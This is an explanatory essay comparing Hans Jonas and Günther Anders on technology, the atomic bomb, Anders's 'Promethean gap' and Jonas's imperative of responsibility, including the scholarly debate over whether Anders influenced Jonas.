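# Hans Jonas and Günther Anders on technology and the nuclear age

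## Who were Jonas and Anders, and did one influence the other?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) and Günther Anders (1902–1992) were German-Jewish philosophers who made modern technology their main subject after the Second World War. Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, argues that people today have a duty to keep a genuinely human life possible on earth. Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Antiquatedness of Man"), published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980, argues that human faculties have fallen behind the things humans make. Anders also campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. The two men shared teachers and knew each other for some seventy years. The political theorist Hannah Arendt was Anders's first wife and a close friend of Jonas. Their arguments about technology are so alike in places that the likeness came up in the two men's letters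 of 1973 and 1974.

### Two careers

Anders grew up as Günther Stern, the son of the child psychologists William and Clara Stern. In 1917, aged fifteen, he went to France with a student unit that harvested crops for the German army. Dawsey (2004), in *History after Hiroshima*, traces his lifelong attention to mass death partly to the maimed soldiers he saw then. He took his doctorate at Freiburg with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of how things appear in experience). A university career required a second thesis, but his plan to write one at Frankfurt on the philosophy of music failed after the young Theodor Adorno criticised it, so he wrote for Berlin newspapers. According to Harold Marcuse's *Günther Anders on the Web*, an editor with too many Sterns on his staff suggested that he name himself something different, so he chose *Anders*, the German word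 for "different".

Anders fled to Paris in March 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936, where he tutored, lectured, wrote screenplays with little success and worked with historical costumes at a Hollywood supplier. In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled in Vienna. He turned down chairs at Halle and the Free University of Berlin, according to Rasini (2022), in *Sulla possibilità del futuro*, and lived from writing and public speaking. From the mid-1950s he devoted much of that work to the campaign against the bomb. He visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1958. He also corresponded at length with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown scouting missions before the Hiroshima raid and later suffered severe psychological problems. In 1967 he sat on the Russell tribunal, which indicted the United States for atrocities in Vietnam.

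Jonas stayed in academia, though he was past fifty before he found a settled post. He came from Mönchengladbach, where his father manufactured textiles, and became a Zionist as a young man. In 1933 he left for Palestine by way of England, vowing to return only as a soldier in a victorious army. Rachel Salamander, the Munich bookseller who recorded Jonas's *Memoirs* (2008), writes in her foreword that he kept this vow, serving five years with the British and entering Germany in uniform in 1945. He learned only after the war that his mother had died at Auschwitz. He served again in the Israeli war of 1948–49, then took a visiting post at McGill University in Montreal, moved to Carleton in Ottawa, and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 to 1976.

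Jonas first became known for a study of gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that despised the material world. He then developed a philosophy of living organisms, and turned to ethics last. After decades of working in English, he wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German because he was in his seventies and could express himself faster in his native language. The book became something of a best seller in West Germany. Salamander remarks that no other exiled German-Jewish philosopher of his generation, Anders included, was as famous there.

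Jonas and Anders had different relationships with Martin Heidegger, though writers often call both men his students. Heidegger wrote *Being and Time* and rose to prominence in German philosophy in the 1920s. Jonas left Husserl in 1924 to study with Heidegger at Marburg and wrote his doctoral thesis under him. Anders already had his doctorate from Husserl when he attended Heidegger's Marburg courses. Dries (2018), in *Günther Anders aktuell*, observes that lists of "Heidegger's children" consistently include Jonas but regularly leave Anders out.

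Jonas and Anders both turned against their teacher, Heidegger, who had sided with the Nazis. When Jonas met him again, long after the war, he hoped for something like an apology and left after twenty minutes without one. Anders attacked Heidegger's philosophy. Dawsey (2017), in *Ontology and Ideology*, treats his critiques of *Being and Time* and of the later work as parts of one confrontation with the reactionary character of Heidegger's thought.

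Sources disagree on when Anders received his doctorate. Rasini, Marcuse and Schraube (2005), in *Anders, Günther*, give 1923, while Dawsey and Dries give 1924. The later date is slightly more likely because Dries co-edited Anders's early philosophical writings, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison with Jonas.

The accounts agree that Jonas and Anders met in Freiburg, which Rasini dates to 1921, but differ over when they became friends. *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, an article in Historical Materialism, describes them as already close friends there, with Jonas seeing "the aura of genius" in Anders. Toya (戸谷, 2018), in *テクノロジーと想像力* ("Technology and Imagination"), writes that they met in Husserl's class at Freiburg and grew close later, after running into each other in Eduard Spranger's class in Berlin. Rasini thinks that nothing came of the Freiburg meeting and that they met again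 at Marburg in 1925, in the Heidegger course where Anders met Arendt. In 1991, Jonas recalled that he had known Anders as a student under the name of Stern, made friends with him and stayed in touch. His recollection makes a youthful friendship hard to deny, though it doesn't establish in which city it began.

### The premise they share

According to the Viennese philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann, Jonas and Anders both start from the assumption that humanity has had the means to destroy itself since 1945, and that the moral philosophy they inherited did not address this possibility. Toya rates Liessmann's comparison of the two men above earlier ones.

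According to Jonas, older ethics assumed that the people who act and the people they affect live at the same time, and mostly near one another. It assumed that people need little foresight, because the good or harm of a deed shows in the deed itself or soon afterwards. It also assumed that human nature stays the same whatever tools people use, and that the tools are morally neutral because they do nature no serious damage. A rule against theft works well under these conditions, because thief and victim are contemporaries and anyone can see what the theft did. Jonas argued that modern technology has removed these conditions. Its effects reach across the planet and into the lives of people not yet born, and they come from collective action, in which "doer, deed, and effect are no longer the same" as they were between neighbours. Technology might now also alter human nature.

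Anders started from the person who acts. People can destroy a city more easily than they can picture the result, and they can feel and take responsibility for even less of it than they can picture. He called this growing distance between making and imagining the Promethean gap. He also judged traditional ethics more harshly than Jonas did. In 1979 he wrote that all religious and philosophical ethics up to then had become obsolete "without exception and in their entirety", blown up at Hiroshima and gassed at Auschwitz. Jonas thought the old norms of justice, mercy and honesty still held for everyday dealings between people who are close to one another, but governed a shrinking share of what human beings do.

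Jonas and Anders both thought humanity could end in two ways. It could die out, or it could live on but lose whatever makes its life human. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, finds both dangers in each author, but says that Anders expected physical extinction to come directly from the bomb, while Jonas thought more of indirect routes such as pollution, overpopulation and the engineering of living things.

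### Priority and influence

Anders published well before Jonas. His 1956 volume already contained his analysis of the bomb and of people's failure to grasp it. Jonas gave a lecture on technology and responsibility in September 1972, published it in the journal *Social Research* in 1973 and reprinted it in his *Philosophical Essays* in 1974. His main book followed in 1979, and its English version in 1984. Anders's second volume came out only in 1980, so the case that he influenced Jonas has to rest mainly on the first volume and on his shorter nuclear writings from the years around and after it.

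Grelz argues that Anders anticipated the idea of global responsibility for which Jonas later became famous, and that both the biographies and the texts support the view that Jonas drew on him. Rasini agrees that Anders came first and holds that Jonas's heuristics of fear, his method of imagining a threatened loss in order to learn what needs protecting, has its roots in reflections like those of Anders. But the earlier date doesn't prove influence, since two refugees with the same teachers, looking at the same weapons, could well have arrived at similar thoughts separately. The letters are therefore relevant evidence.

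In 1973 Anders wrote to Jonas that he had found in one of Jonas's works an extraordinary resemblance to his own positions, down to particular formulations. Rasini, who cites the letter from Anders's papers in Vienna, detects a little sarcasm in it and suggests that the work was perhaps the *Social Research* essay. Grelz, drawing on Jonas's papers in Konstanz, reports a much friendlier exchange. Before *Philosophical Essays* appeared, Jonas sent Anders an apology for placing himself too close to Anders's arguments. Anders answered that there was still much to say about technology and responsibility. After reading the book, he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father.

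The two reports fit together if Jonas published the essay, Anders remarked pointedly on the likeness, Jonas apologised, and Anders was then gracious. On this reading, Jonas was answering a complaint, so his apology is weaker evidence about his sources than an unprompted confession would be. But the sequence is inferred from the dates. Grelz's footnote lists two letters, of 24 January and 11 August 1974, both from Anders to Jonas. She neither quotes nor dates the apology, so its wording and how much Jonas conceded in it remain unknown. The compliment is also hard to interpret. Anders was older and had published first, so a joke that makes him the son could be generous or a last small dig about who had originated the ideas.

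We can safely conclude that Anders saw the resemblance by 1973 and told Jonas so. If Grelz's report of the apology is right, Jonas accepted that he had something to apologise for, and so wrote the final version of *The Imperative of Responsibility* knowing that Anders had put forward similar ideas first. Neither scholar produces evidence that Jonas had read the 1956 volume before he gave his lecture in 1972. The apology doesn't settle the question, because Jonas could have apologised for coming too close to his friend's ideas whether he had borrowed them, half remembered them, or discovered them too late.

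The surrounding evidence is mixed. Jonas's widow, Lore, recalls in her introduction to the *Memoirs* that people sometimes rebuked him for not citing earlier thinkers, and that he would reply with a quip of his friend Gershom Scholem's: "Thinking for yourself is good for you." That reply is as consistent with unacknowledged influence as with Jonas having worked out his ideas alone. Anders also claimed priority over Herbert Marcuse, telling Marcuse's grandson that much of *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) was already in his own book of 1956. He may have been right both times, but his belief that he came first is weak evidence that others had copied him.

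Grelz also points to a passage in *Philosophical Essays* where Jonas recommends a healthy fear of "our own 'Promethean' power". The adjective, which Jonas puts in quotation marks, does sound like Anders. But Prometheus, who stole fire for mankind, is a very familiar emblem of technology, so I would not expect the word alone to persuade a sceptic.

Scholars also disagree about how close the two men were, which bears on the question of influence. Grelz speaks of a lifelong intellectual friendship, and Toya says they met again in America in 1949 and exchanged letters for years afterwards. Rasini thinks it more accurate to describe each man as attached to Arendt than to the other, and notes that Jonas mentions Anders only in passing in his memoirs and calls him ambitious and vain. A cool relationship would weaken the assumption that they had discussed these questions for decades, but it would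 not rule out influence, since Jonas could still have read Anders's work.

In a 1991 account quoted by Toya, Jonas said that the bomb had shaken Anders and become the turning point of his philosophy, but had never affected Jonas himself to that degree. Jonas was an interested party, and he was describing what motivated each man, not what either had read of the other. His account therefore doesn't rule out influence, since an author can have his own reasons for alarm and still take from another the terms in which he expresses it.

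### The contrast with Jaspers

Grelz wrote partly in response to Mats Andrén, who had credited a different philosopher, Karl Jaspers (1883–1969), with anticipating the world responsibility of the 1970s and 1980s. Jaspers, who had supervised Arendt's thesis at Heidelberg, gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book. He too feared the end of humanity and thought it brave to let oneself "be shaken to the core".

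Grelz nevertheless distinguishes Anders and Jonas from Jaspers in two ways. First, Anders and Jonas each expressed responsibility as an imperative, a command about how to act, while Jaspers offered political principles for securing world peace. Second, responsibility relies on imagination for Anders and Jonas, and on reason for Jaspers.

Anders would have welcomed the separation. In 1958 he complained to Arendt that Jaspers's booklet lacked urgency and that its tone could move nobody, and the next year he called his own arguments "starkly anti-Jasperian". Jonas felt more warmly toward Jaspers and sought him out immediately when he reached Germany in 1945.

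Grelz finds no evidence that Jaspers ever read *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. She thinks a debt to Anders is unlikely, because Jaspers was already writing about mankind's ruin by its own technical apparatus around 1930, before the atomic bomb existed. If Jaspers could reach such a similar alarm without Anders, the similarity between Jonas and Anders cannot by itself show whether one influenced the other. The main evidence is then a handful of letters.

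The grouping also suits Anders better than Jonas. The German title of Jonas's main book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, names a principle, though the book also states an imperative. More importantly, the book's argument relies only partly on imagination. In *The Life and Thought of Hans Jonas*, Wiese describes Jonas as wanting a rational "ultimate justification" of responsibility that people without religious faith would also have to accept. Jonas agrees with Anders about how people come to notice the danger, but he is closer to Jaspers on what could show them that they have a duty to prevent it.

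## What did Anders mean by the Promethean gap and the antiquatedness of man?

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) used the term Promethean gap for every way in which people fail to keep pace with their own products, including the distance between what they can make and what they can imagine. He called the resulting condition the antiquatedness of man. People are no worse or more stupid than their grandparents, but in one of his images they now loiter among their machines like bewildered dinosaurs.

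### Unequal faculties

Anders regarded making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility as separate faculties, each of which can cope only with things up to a certain size. People can extend what they make and think almost at will, but they can stretch their imagination much less and their feeling hardly at all. He supposed that these differences were biologically useful, and saw a problem only when they grew so large that a person's faculties no longer dealt with the same object. His example is a bomber pilot who told an interviewer that during his flight he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

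Anders listed four forms of this gap. One is between making and imagining, since people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture its consequences. Another is between doing and feeling, since they can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them or repent. A third, just as wide, is between knowledge and conscience. A worker may know that his factory produces poison gas and still feel that his own job is respectable. The last is between the manufactured device and the human body. Engineers redesign machines all the time, while the body of a rocket builder hardly differs from a cave-dweller's. Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, but Anders thought this was only one case of a much wider pattern.

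In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders put figures on the gap. He wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one human being and may be able to imagine ten deaths, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He concluded, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." The reasoning is that people hold back from killing partly because picturing the victim horrifies them. If a deed is too large to picture, this restraint is missing, so mass murder can be easier to commit than a single murder.

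The figures are illustrations, not measurements. Anders called exaggeration part of his method, arguing that some changes in people are too faint to see without it. His order of the faculties is plausible, but the step from weak feeling to weak restraint is less secure, because people also hold back on principle. A pilot can refuse to bomb a city because he thinks it wrong to kill civilians, even if he can't imagine a hundred thousand of them. Anders needs a further argument to show that principles fail as well, and he drew it from the way people work.

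### Promethean shame

The gap between device and body produces a feeling that Anders called Promethean shame. He first described it in his California diary in March 1942, after visiting an exhibition of machinery with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of his clumsy hands and, more deeply, of having been born, through a blind and old-fashioned process, instead of made like the machines, which engineers had calculated down to the last detail.

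Anders argued that few people could take a maker's pride in machines, because almost nobody had built them. In his view, ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries found the new devices strange, and factory workers each contributed too little to recognise themselves in the result. He also denied that he was repeating the familiar complaint that modern society treats people as things, since T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing. T. judged himself by standards suited to machines and thought he deserved contempt.

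Anders told a similar story about a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man complained that the doctors could not preserve him like fruit and had no "spare men" to replace him with, as one replaces a light bulb. He felt that being irreplaceable was a defect, though humanists had traditionally prized it.

A few anecdotes are weak evidence for a claim about a whole age. Anders conceded that Promethean shame is rarely visible, and explained that people who are ashamed try to hide it, sometimes by acting as if they had no shame. That may well be true, but then almost any behaviour could count as a sign of shame.

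Anders's most public example is General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. As Anders tells it, MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war, and the authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain". They fed the computer data about the American and enemy economies. Because it could process only quantities, dead people and ruined countries counted as profits or losses, and nobody asked it whether the war would be just. The computer calculated that the war would be a loss-making business. MacArthur left the army and became president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests he may have taken the job to get revenge by ruling over the devices that had humiliated him.

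Anders labelled this suggestion about the general's motive "philosophy fiction", but he told the story of the computer as fact. In standard histories, President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly challenging his policy. MacArthur did later take a senior post at Remington Rand, which made office machines and computers. The story is therefore better read as a parable than as evidence. Anders thought it very lucky that the calculation came out against the war, but he still called the episode humanity's greatest self-inflicted defeat, because people had let a device decide whether they might live.

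### Apocalypse blindness

In the mid-1950s, Anders saw less fear of the bomb than he would have expected during a flu epidemic, even though writers were calling the time an age of anxiety. He used the term "apocalypse blindness" for this inability to see the possible end of humanity as a real danger, and he thought its main cause was the Promethean gap. He argued that people can fear their own death, but sharing the fear of ten others is already too much for them, and they feel nothing at the thought of everyone's death.

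Anders also looked for causes in recent history, beginning with the belief in progress. People who grew up with it saw history as endless improvement, in which anything bad was merely not yet better and would soon be past, so they could not imagine history ending badly. Christians who dreaded the Last Judgement had at least known fear on the right scale. Anders added that people who have given up on progress still expect the world to carry on, out of habit.

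Modern work also contributes. In a large organisation, each employee performs one step, often without knowing what it is for, and is considered conscientious if he performs it well. Anders called this "medial" because it falls between acting and being acted on. He wrote that the employee of an extermination camp had not "acted" but worked. Anders needs this argument to answer the example of the pilot who refuses on principle. A person may sincerely believe that killing is wrong but never notice that the rule applies to him, because he sees only his own step. This explains well how clerks and factory workers can take part in a massacre, but it explains less about the people at the top, who see the whole plan.

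Finally, people stop taking in what they cannot influence. In 1957 Anders blamed a "competence-craze", the conviction that every problem belongs to some group of specialists. On this view the bomb is a matter for politicians and the military, and other people conclude that because they are not allowed to meddle, they need not worry either. Anders answered that nobody is competent here, since a president can no more imagine the end of the world than a miner can. This is a strong argument against letting specialists decide how much danger humanity should accept. It doesn't show that specialist knowledge is useless for reducing the danger, and Anders tends to conflate the two claims.

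Anders noted that scientists were the people most agitated about the bomb, which fits poorly with his theory. If the people who knew most were also the most afraid, then knowledge can help someone feel a danger, and the gap is not equally wide for everybody. Anders hoped that people could narrow it by stretching their moral imagination and finding the courage to be afraid, but he held that it existed regardless of person or rank.

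### The argument about the bomb

Anders opens his 1956 Dissent essay, *Reflections on the H Bomb*, with the claim that modern people regard only their own power as infinite. They cannot create a world from nothing, as God was supposed to have done, but they can reduce one to nothing. Anders tries to show that the usual ways of thinking about weapons fail for such power.

Anders argued that the bomb cannot be a means, because a means disappears into the end it serves. The bomb's effect would be greater than any political or military purpose, and it would destroy that purpose along with the world in which people pursue purposes. He also thought that enlarging the arsenals was pointless, because once there are enough bombs to kill everyone, more bombs can only make humanity "deader than dead", as he put it in 1957.

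This argument works for an all-out nuclear war but not for every use of a nuclear weapon. The United States dropped two bombs in 1945, and its government and war aims survived. So Anders overstated his case when he wrote that even the bomb's smallest effect would exceed any human purpose. He had a better reply to people who wanted to discuss limited, "tactical" strikes. He said they imagined a political situation that existed independently of nuclear weapons, when the weapons already defined the situation in which any strike would take place. This implies, though he doesn't spell it out, that no planner can count on a strike staying limited.

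Anders rejected the claim, made by defenders of deterrence, that states build the bomb only so as not to use it. He answered that no article had ever existed whose whole use lay in not being used. At best, people had sometimes left an article unused because the threat of using it was enough. He added that the Americans had already used the bomb at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

As a generalisation about products, this has aged badly. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and governments have built tens of thousands of warheads and dismantled many of them unused. Anders allowed for non-use as an occasional exception, but it has lasted for more than eighty years. Yet the record doesn't show that deterrence caused the restraint, and it is weak evidence about the remaining risk. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through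 81 years without an explosion in war would have been under 2 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 44 per cent. The record is therefore quite compatible with a risk high enough to make nuclear use probable within a century or two.

Anders could also have denied that the bomb had gone unused, since he argued in 1956 that its owners were using it all the time. Merely by possessing it, he said, they put pressure on every other country and on their own population, because its effects would not stop at a border. He also argued that their tests were not really experiments, because an experiment stays inside the laboratory, while fallout from one explosion had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat 130 kilometres away and killed a member of its crew. The point about tests is good, but the one about possession is too broad.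 If having the bomb already counts as using it, no length of peace could count against him. The point about possession also weakens his claim that the bomb is not a means, because a government that gets its way by threatening to use the bomb has achieved an end without destroying that end.

Anders also didn't think that disarmament could remove the danger. Even if governments stopped testing, then stopped production, and finally destroyed every existing bomb, humanity would still "have" the bomb because it would know how to make one. He compared the blueprints to Plato's ideas, which nobody can destroy. Destroying the bombs would therefore win only a respite. He concluded that people can't get rid of the bomb for good, so they must aim never to use it, even though they will always be able to.

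Anders was right that the knowledge of how to build a bomb will last, short of a collapse of civilisation. But a disarmed state would need time, materials and factories to rearm, and its rivals might notice and react. Anders, who campaigned against the bomb for decades, didn't deny that this respite was worth having, but he wanted to stop people from mistaking it for safety.

If the danger is permanent, the years since 1945 are unlike any earlier period of history. Anders called them the end time. In the magazine Compact, the American editor Robert Bellafiore quotes Anders's distinction between the "time of the end", in which people now live, and the "end of time", which they must keep putting off. They can prolong the end time indefinitely, but they cannot return to the age before it. Anders summed up the change in three statements, one for each age: all human beings are mortal, all human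 beings can be killed, and humanity as a whole can be killed. He thought the last of these changed death itself. People used to die knowing that the world would outlive them and might remember them. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to remember anyone, and it would be as though the dead had never lived.

### A rule about things

Immanuel Kant asked people to act only on maxims, or principles of action, that they could want everyone to follow. Anders extended this test to possessions, arguing that people should own only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own. By the maxim of a thing he meant the way of treating people that its design involves. An official in charge of nuclear weapons might search his conscience and find nothing very wicked there. But Anders thought he should examine the weapons instead, because he deals with the rest of mankind through them. He should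 ask what it would mean to treat people as a hydrogen bomb does, and get rid of the bomb if he couldn't adopt that as his own principle. Anders gave no weight to the official's private decency, because it was limited to the parts of his life that didn't involve the bomb.

The rule works best for things with a single use. A kitchen knife can slice bread or kill someone, and it isn't obvious which of these is its maxim. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the argument about blueprints. If humanity goes on "having" the bomb as long as it knows how to build one, nobody can obey a rule against having it. The rule makes sense only if "having" means physical possession, which is the meaning Anders set aside when he argued that disarmament could not end the danger.

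This rule differs from a formula in Anders's second volume, which tells people to act on maxims that could equally be those of the apparatus to which they belong. Grelz presents the formula as a broader version of Anders's own imperative. Liessmann, whom she quotes, thinks Anders was describing a rule that already governs behaviour in a technological society, more strongly than any moral law. Liessmann's reading fits the first volume much better. There Anders asks people to judge their devices and reject some of them, and he blames large organisations for training employees to fit in. It would be odd if he had later recommended fitting in as a duty. On Liessmann's reading, the earlier rule was Anders's answer to the problem that the later formula describes.

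### Criticism and reception since 2025

In 2025 Christopher John Müller published an English translation of the 1956 volume as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, translating the gap as "Promethean gradient". Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, welcomes the translation but objects that Anders blames mechanisation when he should examine capitalism. Treating the gap as part of the human constitution, affecting everyone alike, obscures the conflict between workers and owners. It also obscures the competition and pursuit of profit that help determine which machines firms build. Dawsey also asks what social force could resist the rule of machines if workers have adapted to it.

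Anders had an answer to part of this. He thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, because the same devices and habits of work existed in Detroit, Wuppertal and Stalingrad, and radioactive air crossed every border. The Soviet bomb does make it hard to treat capitalism as the only cause. But a danger that threatens all classes isn't necessarily produced by all of them, and in places Anders said so himself. He warned that talk of humanity's "suicide" gives an alibi to the people who control the bomb. He also described how manufacturers invent purposes for whatever they produce, and he counted property relations among the things that stop people from concerning themselves with the bomb. His book therefore contains more economics than Dawsey's objection suggests, though he never worked these remarks into an account of who drives technology forward.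 Dawsey's objection holds on the question of who could stop it, since Anders admitted that he couldn't even imagine a different way of organising production.

Recent writers have applied the gap to artificial intelligence. Bellafiore sees it in AI companies whose employees warn that the machines they are building could destroy humanity, and he interprets the wish to merge with such machines as an attempt to escape Promethean shame. A reviewer in Public Discourse thinks technologists innovate faster than anyone can form a moral view of the results, but finds Anders's appeal to feeling too vague to guide them and would replace it with a Christian account of human nature. The AI employees are closer to Anders's gap between knowledge and conscience than to apocalypse blindness in the strict sense, because they talk openly about the danger.

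## Why did Jonas see the greater danger in peaceful technology?

Jonas said in 1991 that the bomb had never shaken him as deeply as it had shaken Anders. He also explained, in a passage that Toya quotes, that the ordinary, peaceful use of technology for profit, comfort and an easier life alarmed him because it has unintended and unavoidable side effects. His contrast with Anders was fair, since Anders, according to the article in Historical Materialism, regarded Hiroshima as a "zero hour" for humanity.

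### The atom bomb and the time bomb

Jonas called the slower danger of peaceful technology a time bomb. An atom bomb goes off because somebody decides to use it, but this danger grows as people in the industrial West simply live their lives. Grelz notes that Jonas includes the hydrogen bomb among the fears he discusses in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. But he thought the nuclear danger was so obvious that states could reduce their arsenals without special help from philosophers.

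Toya thinks Anders could never have accepted this. According to Rasini, the underlying disagreement was that Jonas believed the use of the bomb still depended on human will, while Anders held that people sooner or later use whatever technology produces.

Events since then partly support Jonas. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions rose despite three decades of climate negotiations. But the remaining warheads could still kill a large part of humanity, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Climate change is also no longer hidden, so its obscurity can't be the main reason governments have done so little about it. A better explanation is that a government can scrap surplus warheads without its citizens noticing, whereas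 almost everybody has to give something up if a country stops burning oil. Jonas's remark about profit and comfort explains this better than his claim about which danger is easier to see.

### How useful things become dangerous

Jonas (1973) begins *Technology and Responsibility* with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. The chorus describes man wearing away the earth with his ploughs, yet still calls the earth "deathless" and "unwearied". Jonas uses the passage to illustrate his claim that people in earlier ages had no reason to fear doing nature lasting harm.

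Jonas thought that older tools served a fixed purpose, and people could stop improving them once they did the job. Modern technology has no such stopping point, because science and technology keep advancing each other. Since the seventeenth century, scientists have had to test their theories by experiment, which requires ever more precise instruments. Their discoveries lead to new technology, which gives them better laboratories and new questions. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, lists further causes that Jonas named, including competition, population growth, the hope of an ever better life, and political control.

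The effects of all this activity accumulate. Each generation acts in a world that earlier generations have altered, so past experience becomes a poor guide. The process may eventually use up the conditions it depends on. Jonas inferred that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do and, where they can't, to admit their ignorance and hold back.

Toya argues that the two men diagnosed different problems, since Anders blamed a mismatch between human faculties and Jonas blamed a view of nature that leaves out values. This slightly overstates the difference, because Jonas also wrote that our power to act exceeds our power to foresee and judge, which is close to Anders's Promethean gap. But Toya is right that the argument about values is Jonas's own addition.

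That argument starts from modern science's description of nature as matter without purpose or worth. If the description is complete, values exist only in people's minds, and nothing outside them can show that one person's values are better than another's. Jonas wrote that science had "neutralized" first nature and then man himself. People therefore have the most power just when they know least what to use it for, a condition he called the ethical vacuum. His example was the atom bomb. The destructive force that one may deplore is what makes the bomb technically "better" than its predecessors. If the purpose is to kill efficiently, the bomb counts as progress, and value-free science provides no grounds for objecting to that purpose.

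The vacuum is a lack of justification, and people can still have strong moral feelings without one. Jonas conceded that the feeling for right and wrong survives, though he thought it becomes unsure of itself when science seems to leave it without any basis. This concession makes his diagnosis more plausible, since many physicists who worked with a value-free picture of nature were horrified by the bomb. It also means the vacuum is harder to detect, because people may behave decently for a long time without being able to say why they should.

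Some of Jonas's examples involve no physical destruction. If medicine greatly extended life, people would have to have fewer children, and fewer people would be seeing the world for the first time. Jonas suspected that humanity would lose by this, though he admitted his bias and didn't claim to have settled the matter. He also asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, and how easily doctors might move from relieving patients of their symptoms to relieving society of difficult people. Anders's theory of apocalypse blindness explains little about these cases, because they don't involve a catastrophe. Anders objected to people redesigning themselves, but he thought they did it out of love for machines, and that motive doesn't fit someone who merely wants to live longer.

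### A hydrogen bomb and a diesel car

Toya uses the diesel car to illustrate the harm Jonas feared. Thousands of people help to build a hydrogen bomb, but only a few can order its use. Chiarello (2017), in *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade* ("From Technological Power to the Duty of Responsibility"), quotes Anders's political conclusion: if the owners of one such bomb can decide whether millions live, most of humanity counts for almost nothing and "democracy" is an empty word. Nobody has comparable power over diesel fumes, which come from a vast number of drivers, any of whom could stop without making a measurable difference. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, gives the similar case of a person who drives an SUV to work, breaking no law or accepted norm but still contributing to harming vulnerable people and future generations. Chacón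 Aguirre describes a kind of responsibility suited to such cases, in which everyone who contributes has to answer for what they are doing to change the system, even if nobody is legally liable or blameworthy.

A nuclear bomb starts killing people at once, though fallout and failed harvests could kill more for years. A car's exhaust can damage the lungs of people nearby, but its carbon dioxide affects the climate for centuries, so many of the people it harms are not yet born. Jonas pointed out that "the unborn are powerless" in politics, and that the culprits would be gone by the time they could complain.

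Anders argued that nobody can picture the deaths of millions. Driving presents a different difficulty, because a single trip does so little harm that there is hardly anything to picture. A driver may be able to imagine a flooded coast but not see how this morning's trip is connected to it.

Anders explains the bomb better, since he shows how ordinary people could prepare a massacre without feeling that they were doing anything terrible. Jonas is better on how the car became dangerous, because he shows that the effects of useful inventions can add up to serious harm without anyone being wicked or thoughtless. But he says less about why people carry on once they know. Drivers have heard about climate change for decades, and Anders's gap between knowledge and conscience describes many of them well. Chiarello also thinks that delayed threats such as global warming and the loss of species have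 made Anders relevant again. Anders's theory therefore applies to the harms that worried Jonas most, even though Anders developed it mainly with the bomb in mind.

### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas thought that power creates duty, so people's responsibility grows with their ability to destroy. Chiarello contrasts this with Anders's view that growing power weakens the sense of responsibility. The two claims are compatible, because people can feel less responsible even as their actual responsibility grows.

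Jonas put this duty into a rule, the imperative of responsibility, which requires people to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it more to public policy than to private conduct, since one person's choices rarely have effects on that scale.

Jonas compared the rule with Kant's test for maxims. False promises fail that test because they would no longer work if everyone made them, but there is no contradiction in willing that the present generation live well and be the last. Kant's test assumes a community of people but doesn't require that there always be one. Jonas added that requirement, and he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness.

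Many people who judge actions by their effect on happiness would reject the demand that there should always be a habitable world with people in it. In 1973 Jonas called this proposition persuasive but "undemonstrable". He said that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical" and admitted that this was where "I get stuck". He tried to get further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

### From purpose to duty

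In Theis's reconstruction of the argument, Jonas changed Leibniz's question from why there is something rather than nothing to whether there *ought* to be something. To say that a thing ought to exist is to say that it has value, so Jonas needed to show that value is more than a matter of opinion.

Jonas began with tools. Anyone who knows that a hammer is for hammering can tell a good one from a bad one, whether or not they approve of hammering. But the hammer's purpose belongs to its maker and user, whereas a cat that stalks a mouse in order to eat it has a purpose of its own, even though it presumably has no plan in mind. Jonas then argued from the continuity of evolution. Nature produced human beings, who plainly have purposes, so something like purpose must have been present in nature before there were any minds. He thought that by bringing forth life, nature had shown that life itself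 was at least one of its purposes.

If a being has a purpose, achieving it is good and failing is bad, but only relative to that being. Jonas's decisive claim is that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than a world without purpose. Anyone who denies this, he argues, is caught in "the paradox of a purpose-denying purpose" (quoted in Chernilo 2017, *Responsibility*). He concludes that such a good ought to exist, and that when its existence comes to depend on beings who can choose, they have a duty to ensure it.

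Jonas argued that a fact can contain a duty, and his example was a newborn child. He wrote that its mere breathing addresses an undeniable "ought" to the people around it, to take care of it. He took parents' responsibility for their children as the model for all other responsibility. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, sees this as a reversal of older theories, in which the powerful, such as God or the sovereign, called their subjects to account. In Jonas's ethics, the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable.

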